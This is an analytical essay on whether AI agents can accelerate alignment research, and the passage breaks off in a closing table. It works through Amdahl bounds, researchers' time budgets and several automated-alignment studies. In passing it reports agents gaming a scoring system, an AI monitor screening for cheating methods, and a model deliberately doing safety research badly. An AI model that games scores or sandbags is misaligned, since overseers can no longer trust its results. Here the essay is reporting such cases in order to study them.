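The share of code that AI writes may be a poor guide to how fast a laboratory advances. At Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of merged code by May 2026, and METR later estimated that progress had roughly doubled. At Google, AI also wrote most of the code, but the company measured no doubling. The difference could also be because the two companies use AI very differently.

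Google's finding is also limited because the company assessed itself, using an internal index that outsiders can't compare directly with Anthropic's. AI may have helped even though the index held steady, if its help offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Cotra's reasoning implies that a laboratory can need a growing uplift just to sustain a faster pace, and the same is true of keeping the old pace when hiring slows.

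Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different account in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The effect may have grown since the October report, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant that AI's help was important, not that it made progress faster than usual. The October report deserves more weight because it is based on a measured trend rather than a remark in an interview. But given both accounts, it is hard to treat Google as a clear case of AI failing to accelerate research.

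### Why these figures don't measure alignment research

All of these estimates concern faster progress in capabilities, mostly on clearly specified tasks. A model's AECI score rises when it gets more benchmark questions right, and a computer program or another model can usually mark the answers. METR warned that the acceleration might not extend to messier work. The best models also get nearly everything right on Anthropic's benchmarks, which leaves less room to measure further gains.

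Alignment research has no comparable index. Developers can count how often a model flatters users or misbehaves in a test, but such a score is only a proxy for alignment, which nobody can measure directly. Even if models improved twice as fast on those tests, researchers would not necessarily have learned twice as much about how the models behave elsewhere.

The staff surveys come closer, because alignment researchers use the same coding tools as their colleagues. But the March poll gives a single median for research teams across Anthropic, whose work varies. In April the company described its acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment." Alignment researchers who spend less time on engineering would gain less from the same tools.

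On the other hand, alignment teams may need less compute, in which case more of their uplift would turn into progress. As a made-up example, suppose AI multiplies everyone's code output by eight and helps with nothing else. A capabilities team that used to spend half its time coding has an uplift of 2.83 by Kwa's formula, and with *a* at 0.5 its progress becomes about 1.7 times as fast. An alignment team that also spent half its time coding, but whose work has an *a* of 0.8, would progress 2.3 times as fast. If that alignment team spent only a fifth of its time coding, its uplift would be about 1.5 and its progress would be only 1.4 times as fast, a smaller speedup than the capabilities team's even though it needs less compute.

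## Which parts of alignment research are essential complexity

Coding hours are only a rough guide to how much of an alignment team's work is accidental complexity, because coding involves some decisions about what to find out, and reading, writing and meetings involve plenty of chores. We have to look at individual tasks to test premise 3 of the sceptical argument, that alignment research is largely essential complexity.

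As with payroll software, which parts are essential depends on what people take as given. Alignment research aims to find out whether a model will do what people intend, even in situations nobody has tested, and to fix it if it won't, so researchers can't take any particular benchmark as given.

### Sorting the tasks

Writing experiment code is mostly accidental complexity. Once a researcher has decided to have users state false beliefs and count how often the model agrees, any program that does this correctly will do. Running training is also accidental complexity, because keeping the chips busy and restarting crashed runs is necessary but doesn't change what the experiment is about. Tuning a model against an existing benchmark is largely a search for the training settings that score best.

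Even these tasks involve decisions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of automated red teaming, in which an AI agent tries to provoke another model into misbehaving. The agent has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to construct the test and how to interpret what the model did, even though the task looks routine. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) addresses this problem by splitting a task whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times, which produces a list of more than sixty tasks.

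Building a benchmark involves both accidental work, such as generating 400 test conversations, and essential work, such as deciding whether a model is being sycophantic when it defers to a user who claims to be a doctor.

Choosing what to measure is almost entirely essential complexity. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) calls this formalisation, which means turning a vague concern into a precise question. Researchers studying a model's "persona", for instance, could define it as a pattern that the model's behaviour keeps returning to, as a hidden variable, or as a cluster in its internal activity. Each definition leads to different experiments. Three of the five research agendas Africa considered had yet to find the right precise questions.

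Any number of careful experiments can fail to reveal a mistake at this stage. A researcher looking up how quickly nerve cells reabsorb neurotransmitters found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. The researcher concluded that one of the experiments behind them wasn't measuring reabsorption. Repeating both experiments would probably have confirmed both numbers.

Threat modelling means working out how an AI system could cause serious harm and what would have to go wrong first. It is essential complexity because the reasoning is the whole task, and better tools can only help gather material for it.

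Judging whether a result will hold for more capable models is also part of the essential complexity. Training that removes sycophancy from a small model, for example, might only teach a larger one to recognise the test. The more capable model may not exist yet, and when it does, developers can't safely test it by putting it in a position to do great damage.

Most of the difficulty in combining evidence into a verdict on safety lies in noticing how the pieces depend on one another, not in the arithmetic, which any computer can do. Suppose that ten experiments each have a 30 percent chance of clearing a model that is secretly scheming. If the experiments are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is about 1 in 170,000. If they all rely on one assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, and none of them would catch the model in that case, the chance is about 1 in 10.

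Choosing research directions is essential complexity by definition. *TastyBench*, a project to measure research taste in language models, separates strategic taste (choosing problems) from tactical taste (designing experiments and interpreting ambiguous results). Researchers get feedback on tactical choices within days or weeks, but may wait years to learn whether they chose the right problem.

Most of these tasks are essential, but they probably don't take up most of a researcher's hours. Owen (2024) spoke to eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* and found that coming up with hypotheses seemed quick compared with implementing them. Coding and debugging remained a core part of the job even for senior people. Owen interviewed AI researchers in general rather than alignment researchers specifically, and couldn't say exactly how long planning took because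 it overlapped with designing experiments and reading. Still, the interviews support Leike's view that decisions requiring taste take up little time.

Researchers disagree widely about how much of the work is accidental complexity. Owen asked what would happen if AI could carry out a well-defined experiment, such as replacing one component of a model and measuring the effect. One researcher said it would automate work that takes up 60 percent of their time, which limits the overall speedup to 2.5 times under Amdahl's law. Another said it would save hours or days in a project lasting several months.

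### Three ways to divide the field

People who write about automating alignment have sorted the work in other ways, mostly to predict what AI will be able to take over.

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides alignment work by purpose. Empirical research consists of designing and running experiments for a given idea of what alignment means. Conceptual research applies theory and judgement to improve that idea, including how to measure alignment. Direct work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or supervising it during training. Cotton-Barratt compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering.

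Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, orders research by how people evaluate it. They judge "number-go-up" work by whether some metric improved. They judge "normal science" by whether an experiment was informative, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. Carlsmith includes mathematics in this second group because people can check it reliably. Experiments and formal methods don't help much with conceptual research, so people can only evaluate a claim by thinking and arguing about it. His examples from outside AI are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where people have found it much harder to agree.

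The AI Security Institute's researchers place tasks on a spectrum that they credit to Leike. A crisp task, such as writing code for an experiment, has clear success criteria on which experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light.

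None of the three classifications covers exactly the nine tasks above, so some of the entries in this table are inferences.

| Task | Brooks's distinction | Cotton-Barratt | Carlsmith | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing experiment code | Accidental | Empirical | Normal science | Crisp |
| Running training | Accidental | Empirical or direct | Normal science | Crisp |
| Tuning against a benchmark | Accidental | Empirical or direct | Number-go-up | Mostly crisp |
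| Building the benchmark | Mixed | Conceptual | Normal science | Fuzzy |
| Choosing what to measure | Essential | Conceptual | Normal science or conceptual | Hard to supervise |
| Threat modelling | Essential | Conceptual | Conceptual | Hard to supervise |
| Judging whether a result will hold | Essential | Conceptual | Normal science if testable | Hard to supervise |
| Combining evidence into a verdict | Essential | Conceptual | Conceptual | Hard to supervise |
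| Choosing directions | Essential | Conceptual | Conceptual | Hard to supervise |

The classifications agree about the top and bottom of the table but disagree about the middle. The Institute's researchers list designing evaluations among the empirical tasks that developers plan to automate first. Cotton-Barratt instead classifies benchmark design as conceptual research, even though researchers now do it alongside their experiments, because it is often the hardest part and AI could easily automate the work around it. If he is right, AI agents will soon be able to improve benchmark scores faster than people can design useful benchmarks.

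A deeper disagreement is about interpreting experiments. Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research resembles biology or physics, where people have a good record of working out what results mean. The Institute's researchers think alignment is different because they can't run the decisive test, which is to give a dangerous model the chance to misbehave. Both could be right about different results. Researchers can often check a claim about how today's models generalise by testing its predictions on the next model, but they may not be able to do this for a claim about models far beyond human ability.

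The other two schemes have no separate category for direct work, which includes both accidental and essential complexity in Brooks's sense. Scanning a million training examples for ones that reward flattery is accidental once somebody has defined flattery, while deciding how a model should behave when its user and its developer want different things is essential.

### Essential work can be easy to check

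Essential complexity concerns where a task's difficulty comes from, while the schemes used by Carlsmith and the Institute concern whether anyone can tell a good answer from a bad one. The table is therefore not a single scale from easy to hard with essential work at the hard end.

Finding a mathematical proof can be essential complexity even if the proof is easy to check. In debate, a method some alignment researchers study, two AI systems argue opposite sides so that a human judge can spot the flaws. A researcher might want to prove that honest arguments win under certain conditions. Finding the proof is the problem itself, so better notation or a faster computer wouldn't remove the difficulty. Yet a proof-checking program could verify a formal version in minutes. Carlsmith makes a similar point about Einstein's theory of relativity, which was an enormous conceptual breakthrough but doesn't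 count as conceptual research in his sense because people could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

A silent bug can be accidental complexity and still be hard to detect. Suppose some questions from an honesty test leak into a model's training data. The researcher knows what the program should have done, so the mistake is accidental, but the code runs without an error and the score goes up, as everyone hoped. One researcher Owen interviewed said that bugs that produce wrong results without a crash were much harder to find than the ones in Owen's test task, and that an AI able to fix them would be far more useful.

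Whether a task is essential and how easy it is to check limit speedups in different ways. Brooks's argument limits what people can gain from tools that leave the essential work to them. If a task is easy to check, people may be able to hand it over entirely, as programmers did with choosing registers once compilers could do it. So Amdahl's formula should use the share of time that AI doesn't speed up. This could be smaller than the essential share, if AI can do essential tasks with clear answers, or larger, if silent errors force people to redo accidental work by hand.

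Unfortunately for the plan to automate alignment research, the two properties mostly coincide in the lower half of the table.

### From toy models to real ones

One researcher's estimate suggests that the accidental share can change quickly. Dan Braun works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and specifically on splitting a network's parameters into simpler parts. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, he estimated that 6 to 12 months of better tooling could make this work 3 to 5 times as fast as it had been a year earlier, even if the models stopped improving.

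Braun's team spent most of its time training toy models, tiny networks built for study, with many combinations of settings and examining the metrics and figures to work out what was going wrong. After each round, they either tried more settings or changed the training method. They couldn't simply search for the best combination because they were testing more than 20 possible training objectives and wanted to know how the settings interacted.

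Braun proposed having a large fleet of agents each go through this loop a few times, while people reviewed the most interesting results and decided where to look next. He expected most of the gain to come from running and analysing the batches of experiments, which usually took little thought because the metrics were concrete. He thought designing better training objectives was still too hard for the models available, though a list of mediocre suggestions might give a strong researcher a good idea. He also believed his work was more conceptual than most safety research, so he concluded that the average speedup across the field would be even larger.

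Two months later Braun withdrew that generalisation. He still thought tools could have sped up his earlier work 3 to 5 times, but his team had moved from toy models to real ones. Experiments that used to take less than an hour now took more than three, and the metrics had become less clear. The researchers had to think hard about which variants were worth trying. He expected the same amount of tooling progress to speed up this work 1.5 to 2 times.

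If we treat these estimates as Amdahl bounds, the share of the work that tools couldn't speed up rose from 20–33 percent to 50–67 percent, even though the research agenda and the people stayed the same. Some of the increase was time spent waiting for computers, which isn't essential complexity, but the rest came from having to decide what to try and what the results meant.

Both figures are one person's guesses, and newer models have overtaken the ones he was using, so neither is a good forecast for today. The difference between them is more informative. Researchers like toy models partly because experiments on them are fast and give clear results, which also makes the work easy to automate. Since the aim is to understand real models, a large speedup on toy ones may only bring researchers to the slower work on real models sooner.

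### Insights that take years

Some essential work may also be hard to speed up because each step depends on the one before. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for theoretical work on alignment, makes this argument in *A note about differential technological development*. He imagines that solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be divided into five-year projects for one person each, with many people working in parallel. The other 100 consist of four problems that each need 25 years of continuous thought.

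People can also work on the four hard problems in parallel, with four people on those and 36 on the rest. These 40 people could finish everything in 25 years, and even a million people would need that long.

Soares invented these numbers as an illustration, and his evidence that such problems exist is historical. He doubts that anyone could have arrived at general relativity, or at Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry, without spending years rebuilding the relevant concepts. He also thinks fields often develop around subtly bad ideas until a new generation learns enough from them to find a better approach. In his view, many people can share the work of observing how current models behave, but not the work of developing the right concepts for thinking about minds. He thinks good collaborators can perhaps double the speed of a researcher with an original vision, but a second visionary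 will usually go in a different direction.

One reader objected that Soares's examples all came from mathematics and theory, and that engineers can divide their work much more easily, as rapid technological progress in wartime shows. Another answered that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, but that many engineers could help in parallel once somebody works out how to approach it.

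A further objection is that nobody knows in advance which problems need decades of thought, and cheap experiments may help people find out. The field's history provides some support for this. Carlsmith notes that researchers can now test once purely theoretical hypotheses about deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. More capable AI systems made these tests possible, and researchers didn't first need a complete theory of minds.

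The most direct reply is that AI researchers may think faster than people as well as outnumber them. The estimate of 1.5 million simulated researchers assumes they think 15 times as fast as people, so 25 years of continuous thought would take them 20 months.

This works only if AI can have the insights at all, and it shortens only the time spent thinking. If a fifth of the 25 years was spent waiting for experiments or for other people's criticism, the faster thinker would still need more than six years. Thinking for longer between experiments probably has diminishing returns too, because researchers need new evidence to learn which of their ideas are wrong. And if progress requires a new generation with a fresh perspective, it isn't clear that copies of one model would provide it, although developers train new models far more often than universities train new professors.

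Soares's argument is therefore strong against plans that rely on having many AI researchers, but much weaker against plans that rely on those researchers being fast. Neither he nor his critics have measured how much of alignment research is serial, so the argument can't be used to set a specific limit on the speedup.

### Two time budgets

The possible speedup depends on how researchers divide their time among these different tasks. *What is it like doing AI safety work?* collects interviews with ten researchers, conducted around 2022, before AI agents were useful. Alex Turner, who had done both empirical and theoretical research, said he spent about six hours coding, one hour reading and one or two hours in conversation on an empirical day. On a theory day, he divided his time fairly evenly between reading, writing and thinking.

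The table below shows those days as two 40-hour weeks. The essential hours are invented, based on the assumptions that a tenth of coding time is spent deciding what the experiment should show and that theorists work out much of their argument while writing it down.

| Activity | Empirical week | Essential hours | Conceptual week | Essential hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and running experiments | 30 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
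| Reading | 5 | 2 | 13 | 6 |
| Conversation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing | 0 | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| Thinking | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 40 | 8 | 40 | 28 |

In a 40-hour week, the Amdahl bound on speedup is 40 divided by the number of essential hours. A perfect tool for accidental work could therefore make the empirical researcher at most 5 times as fast and the conceptual researcher at most 1.4 times as fast.

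These answers are only as good as the guesses behind them, and the guess matters most for the empirical researcher.

| Essential hours per week | Amdahl bound | Speedup if other work is 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 14 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 28 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 1.25 | 1.2 |

Suppose nine of the 30 coding hours are essential, rather than three, because the researcher keeps stopping to ask whether a strange result is a bug or a discovery. The essential total rises to 14 hours and the bound falls from 5 to 2.9. If the essential total is only two hours, the 5 percent that would make Leike's view about right, the bound is 20. Few researchers could say from memory whether they spend two hours a week on such decisions or four, but four would halve the bound. Four extra essential hours would barely change the conceptual researcher's bound.

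The essential share also varies between one person's projects. Ethan Perez, another of the ten, described spending about a month deciding what to do, one to six months implementing it, and a month writing it up. If only the first month were essential, automating the rest could speed up his shortest projects by at most a factor of 3 and his longest by at most a factor of 8.

Many projects need both kinds of work. Suppose one takes 30 weeks of empirical research followed by 10 weeks of conceptual research, with the essential hours in the first table. Perfect tools would cut the empirical part to 6 weeks and the conceptual part to 7. The project would go 3.1 times as fast, and the conceptual share of the total time would rise from a quarter to more than half.

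All these figures measure gains over research without AI. Researchers who already use AI have less accidental work left to remove, so a time diary from 2026 would give a lower maximum for any further speedup. But accidental work also comes back, because new experiments often need things that existing software wasn't built for. One machine learning researcher has observed that, for this reason, anyone doing novel work will always spend most of their time fixing broken tools. Each new kind of experiment therefore creates more chores that AI could remove, which supports the proponents' case, though mathematicians report far fewer such chores.

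For the conceptual researcher, even a modest improvement in thinking helps more than perfect tools for everything else. John Wentworth, a theorist, told the interviewers that he had started working through problems at a whiteboard with a colleague who asked for examples and questioned why each step worked. He estimated this made him 2 to 5 times as productive at theory. If AI could provide the same speedup for all 28 essential hours, the conceptual researcher's bound would rise from 1.4 to between 2.9 and 7.1. In March 2026, Africa expected a gain of about 2 times from using AI as a sparring partner for formalisation, and no large jump in the following 18 months.

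## Whether AI can do the essential parts

Africa's estimate assumes that a person does the thinking while AI helps. Premise 4 of the sceptical argument, that AI is a tool like the earlier ones, rests on the same assumption.

The objection is that an automated alignment researcher does the essential part of the work. A compiler carries out decisions that a programmer has already made, whereas an agent that proposes hypotheses, chooses experiments to test them and drops ideas when the results disappoint is making the kind of decision Brooks called essential. If agents do this well, his argument puts no limit on the gain. A laboratory hiring a second researcher doesn't estimate the benefit from the share of the first one's week spent on chores. If AI agents are more like colleagues than compilers, the relevant law would be Brooks's separate one about the effort of coordinating extra workers.

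Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks a lot depends on who proposes the research directions. He wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that proposing them was the only meaningful role a person played in the company's April experiment, and that the real question is when machines will be able to do it effectively.

A test of premise 4 is fair only if the set of essential tasks doesn't change after the results come in. These tasks include forming hypotheses, designing experiments, choosing what to measure, and deciding whether a model is safe.

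### A weak teacher and a strong student

The April experiment used a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. Wen and colleagues used a small language model as the teacher and one eight times its size as the student. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The teacher often picks wrongly, so a student that copies it will learn its mistakes. Ideally, the student would learn from the teacher's labels what the task is, then use its greater ability to do it better than the teacher.

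Each training method received a score for the share of the performance gap it recovered:

PGR = (A − W) / (B − W)

W is the teacher's accuracy, B is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels, and A is the student's accuracy after training with only the teacher's help. For example, if W is 60 percent and B is 80 percent, a method that recovers 0.23 of the gap between them brings A to about 65 percent, and one that recovers 0.97 brings it to just over 79 percent.

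Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97. The agents used 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

The agents devised their own methods. One kept a training example only if the teacher's label fitted the way the student already grouped similar examples internally. It recovered 0.75 of the gap, and Wen and colleagues described it as "alien". The agents also succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail. They did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps. Without one, they would run a quick, small experiment to test an assumption before committing to a full training run.

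The comparison with people favors the agents, though. The two researchers only tuned existing methods. If they worked eight-hour days, they put in about 110 hours, compared with the agents' 800. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts for scoring, so luck probably contributed to their best result. Some agents gamed the scoring, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

Clark also undercounts what people contributed. They chose the problem, built the datasets, removed patterns that would have given the answers away, and chose the recovered gap as the measure. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. A second team of nine agents without these hints soon converged on similar ideas and reached somewhat under 0.7, almost three times the human baseline. This compares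 only two teams, but it suggests that a few words of human direction helped a good deal.

Anthropic drew a different lesson, that generating many ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. This seems right for problems like this one, where an agent can try an idea and get a score in a couple of hours. A researcher with poor taste and a thousand attempts will beat one with good taste and five attempts if a reliable score identifies the best result. Without a reliable score, the extra attempts mostly add results that somebody has to interpret.

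### Trying the methods elsewhere

The agents' best method carried over to two other tasks, recovering 0.94 of the gap on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its products. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results had "vanished in production", but the test was weaker than that suggests. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder both call the method the agents' best, whereas the technical report identifies it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the small models. Wen and colleagues also suspect that they applied it badly. The method uses the student's own preferences to correct the teacher's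 labels. They had measured those preferences only by having Sonnet 4 choose A or B in a single word, and the preferences came out too weak to correct much.

One failed trial of one idea can't show that the agents' methods don't scale, but Wen and colleagues found that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they worked with. Someone has to work out which features a method depends on and whether a different model will share them, and in this experiment people did that.

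### Ten failures at once

Four months later Anthropic published a broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to retrain small models that misbehaved in ten ways. These included sycophancy, deception, power seeking, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training) and answering confidently without knowing the answer.

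For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, running Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours searching for a fix. Each agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a method, described it in a short paper and submitted the code to an AI monitor. The monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score, posted it for the others and started again.

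The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated the fraction of the distance to a perfect score that the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closes half the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of one-third but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't do well by improving only on the easy benchmarks. They excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

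The fixes generalised fairly well. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents never saw. Selected methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced misbehaviour in almost every comparison under Petri, a tool that has one AI system act out scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. This is stronger evidence than the April result because it covers ten problems and the researchers didn't choose methods by their Petri scores.

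In the separate trial where Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the agent tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution needed only around 2,400 training examples and scored 65 percent on the Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The agent could write training data but wasn't allowed to propose new training methods, so this trial shows less about invention than the main study does.

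### Did the agents need people's ideas?

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

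The comparison favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as even. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could learn from every attempt. A person who could have run even ten half-hour experiments might have fixed an obvious flaw. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, a problem that a second attempt often solves.

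The agents' figure is also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so chance may have inflated it. If all 150 methods were equally good and closed 20 percent of the distance on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points from chance alone, the highest score would be about 28 percent. The tests on unseen benchmarks show that the agents' methods improved the models, but the comparison with people used the scores that the agents had been trying to raise.

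Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas helped the agents. They gave 30 fresh runs a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, although varied starting points had made a large difference in April. The newer model may need less guidance, or the survey of past research may have already given the agents what the human ideas would have added.

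The survey is a reason to doubt that the agents managed without human direction. They read it in every run, and it shaped what they tried. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a technique that people had published in 2023. On power seeking, 95 percent used one family of existing techniques. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a sycophancy run, the agents closed 21 percent of the distance instead of 29, though this compares only one run of each version. So an extra idea from a researcher added nothing to what the agents could already get from years of earlier research. That is encouraging for a field with a large literature, but less helpful for a problem that nobody has written much about.

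Agents could be pushed to depart from the literature. Two further agents had to convince an AI judge that their methods were novel, and their winning methods scored much higher on novelty than the human ideas. On the Petri audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

People also built the benchmarks. When the agents worked on a single benchmark instead of several, their fixes didn't generalise. The agents therefore depended on people choosing tests that led to real improvements rather than narrow tricks. If a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark, the agents have nothing to work towards.

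Chen and colleagues changed the study's title to reflect this. The first version was called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, those researchers already know how to describe and measure. The first version also stated that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The revision says only that benchmarks set in advance decide this, which is more accurate because fallible people chose the benchmarks.

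### Choosing the next experiment

In both Anthropic studies, the agents could make up for poor choices by trying more things. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested agents' choices more directly by limiting the number of experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn gave each model a research problem and 40 hours on a single chip. The model could only describe experiments in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code and reported the results, so differences in coding skill couldn't affect the comparison. The eight problems were new and secret, and included choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who used the same coding model but had no AI help with designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt was the standard for comparison.

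The result is a compute multiplier. A model that needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The model's attempts cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123. This is the best evidence that AI can do a kind of work Brooks would have called essential, because the model's only job was to decide what to try and what to conclude.

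In the model of labour and compute, choosing experiments 2.3 times as efficiently has the same effect as having 2.3 times as many chips. If labour and compute matter equally, this makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. For alignment work that needs little compute, with an exponent of 0.8 on labour, progress is only about 1.2 times as fast. These figures exclude the time researchers save by not designing the experiments themselves.

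The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of the models' final results, compared with the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. Much of the recent progress has therefore been in reaching a good result sooner.

Jaffe and Sherburn also used a model to label 540 of the submitted solutions by novelty. Most of the better ones combined known techniques, a few modified one, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts didn't invent anything either, so this doesn't prove that models can't have new ideas. Of the experts' submissions, 72 percent combined known techniques, 20 percent followed standard recipes and 8 percent modified something. Good research on problems of this size apparently doesn't require much invention.

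The experts were better at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest began by running the same experiment several times to see how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. In an alignment project, this habit could easily lead it to claim, from one lucky run, that a model has become more honest. But the habit looks like one that a developer could train away or a researcher could fix with an instruction.

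### Choosing between proposals

TasteVal gave the models their problems. A separate benchmark, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tests whether models can tell a promising project from a weak one. AI safety researchers scored research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, and models then predicted which of two proposals the researchers preferred. Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the 92 pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed 77 percent of the time.

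With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than chance. Opus 5 scored near chance, though it was among the strongest models on other tests. Choosing experiments for a given problem and choosing the problem seem to be fairly separate skills, at least in current models.

The human figure also needs careful reading, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a large gap in scores where the researchers felt confident after discussing the proposals. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were worth doing, so the researchers may have been wrong even when they agreed. If experienced researchers can hardly agree on a good proposal until they have talked it over, AI has a low standard to meet, but it will also be hard to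 tell when AI has met it.

### A proof that needed a new construction

Mathematics provides the clearest case of AI doing conceptual work, because a computer can check the answer. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for the proof checker Lean.

A unique game is a puzzle with many constraints, each linking two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. If some solution meets every constraint, it is easy to find. But Subhash Khot conjectured that no efficient method can tell puzzles in which nearly all the constraints can be met from ones in which hardly any can. Many results about the limits of approximation depended on this conjecture. People were still making progress when the AI proof arrived. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer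 scientists rushed to publish a milestone of their own after hearing rumours of the AI proof.

Proofs in this area often depend on a code, a redundant way of writing down a solution so that a few spot checks will expose a false one. The AI proof uses a new code. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years. She called it "a completely new bizarre code", different from both the long code and the short code specialists already knew. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, also classed the proof's central device as new, meaning that a literature search found no precedent for it, although its parts were classical. Xie used AI to read the proofs and regards these verdicts as provisional, but Moshkovitz independently reached much the same view.

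Finding this construction was essential work by any reasonable reading of Brooks, so premise 4 is false as a general claim about AI.

The proof is weaker evidence that AI can invent whole theories. Of the 372 groups of results that OpenAI released, Xie examined 38 chosen for their prominence and found that they often applied established methods in new settings. None introduced a foundational theory on the scale of Grothendieck's theory of motives. Soares's argument was about insights of that size, so this evidence doesn't refute it. But AI has just settled hundreds of questions in the field at once, so it would be rash to rely on his argument for long.

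Khot had also stated the conjecture precisely, and Lean could confirm the answer without anyone following the argument. This mattered because Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Alignment researchers who want a theorem about, say, when honest arguments win a debate could benefit in the same way. But they would still have to decide whether the theorem's assumptions describe real models and judges, because a proof checker can't verify that.

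### A benchmark for safety research

Agents do so well when they have a score that one response is to provide more scores. In November, *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposed that the field should build a large, general benchmark of AI safety research tasks. The benchmark doesn't exist yet, and its name is provisional. Smaller benchmarks cover particular skills. AuditBench, for example, covers finding hidden problems in models.

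Each proposed task, such as making a model more resistant to jailbreaks, would have a numerical result that anyone could verify. Researchers could then see which tasks to delegate to which model, and developers might compete to top the leaderboard, as they already do on benchmarks for capabilities research. The benchmark could also help catch a model that deliberately does safety research badly. frmsaul points out that OpenAI has already reported this behaviour in GPT-6 Astra.

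It would be useful, but a high score on it would show only that AI can do the tasks people have managed to turn into numbers. frmsaul accepts this and expects people to keep building threat models, designing metrics and interpreting surprising results. Some questions may be impossible to turn into numbers, including whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

### Where the line falls

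Brooks's distinction is a poor predictor of which tasks AI can do. Agents have done several essential tasks as well as or better than the people they were compared with. In each case, someone had already supplied a way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

| Essential task | Best evidence | Who does it better, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing fixes for a failure with benchmarks | Chen and colleagues | Probably AI, if it can make many attempts |
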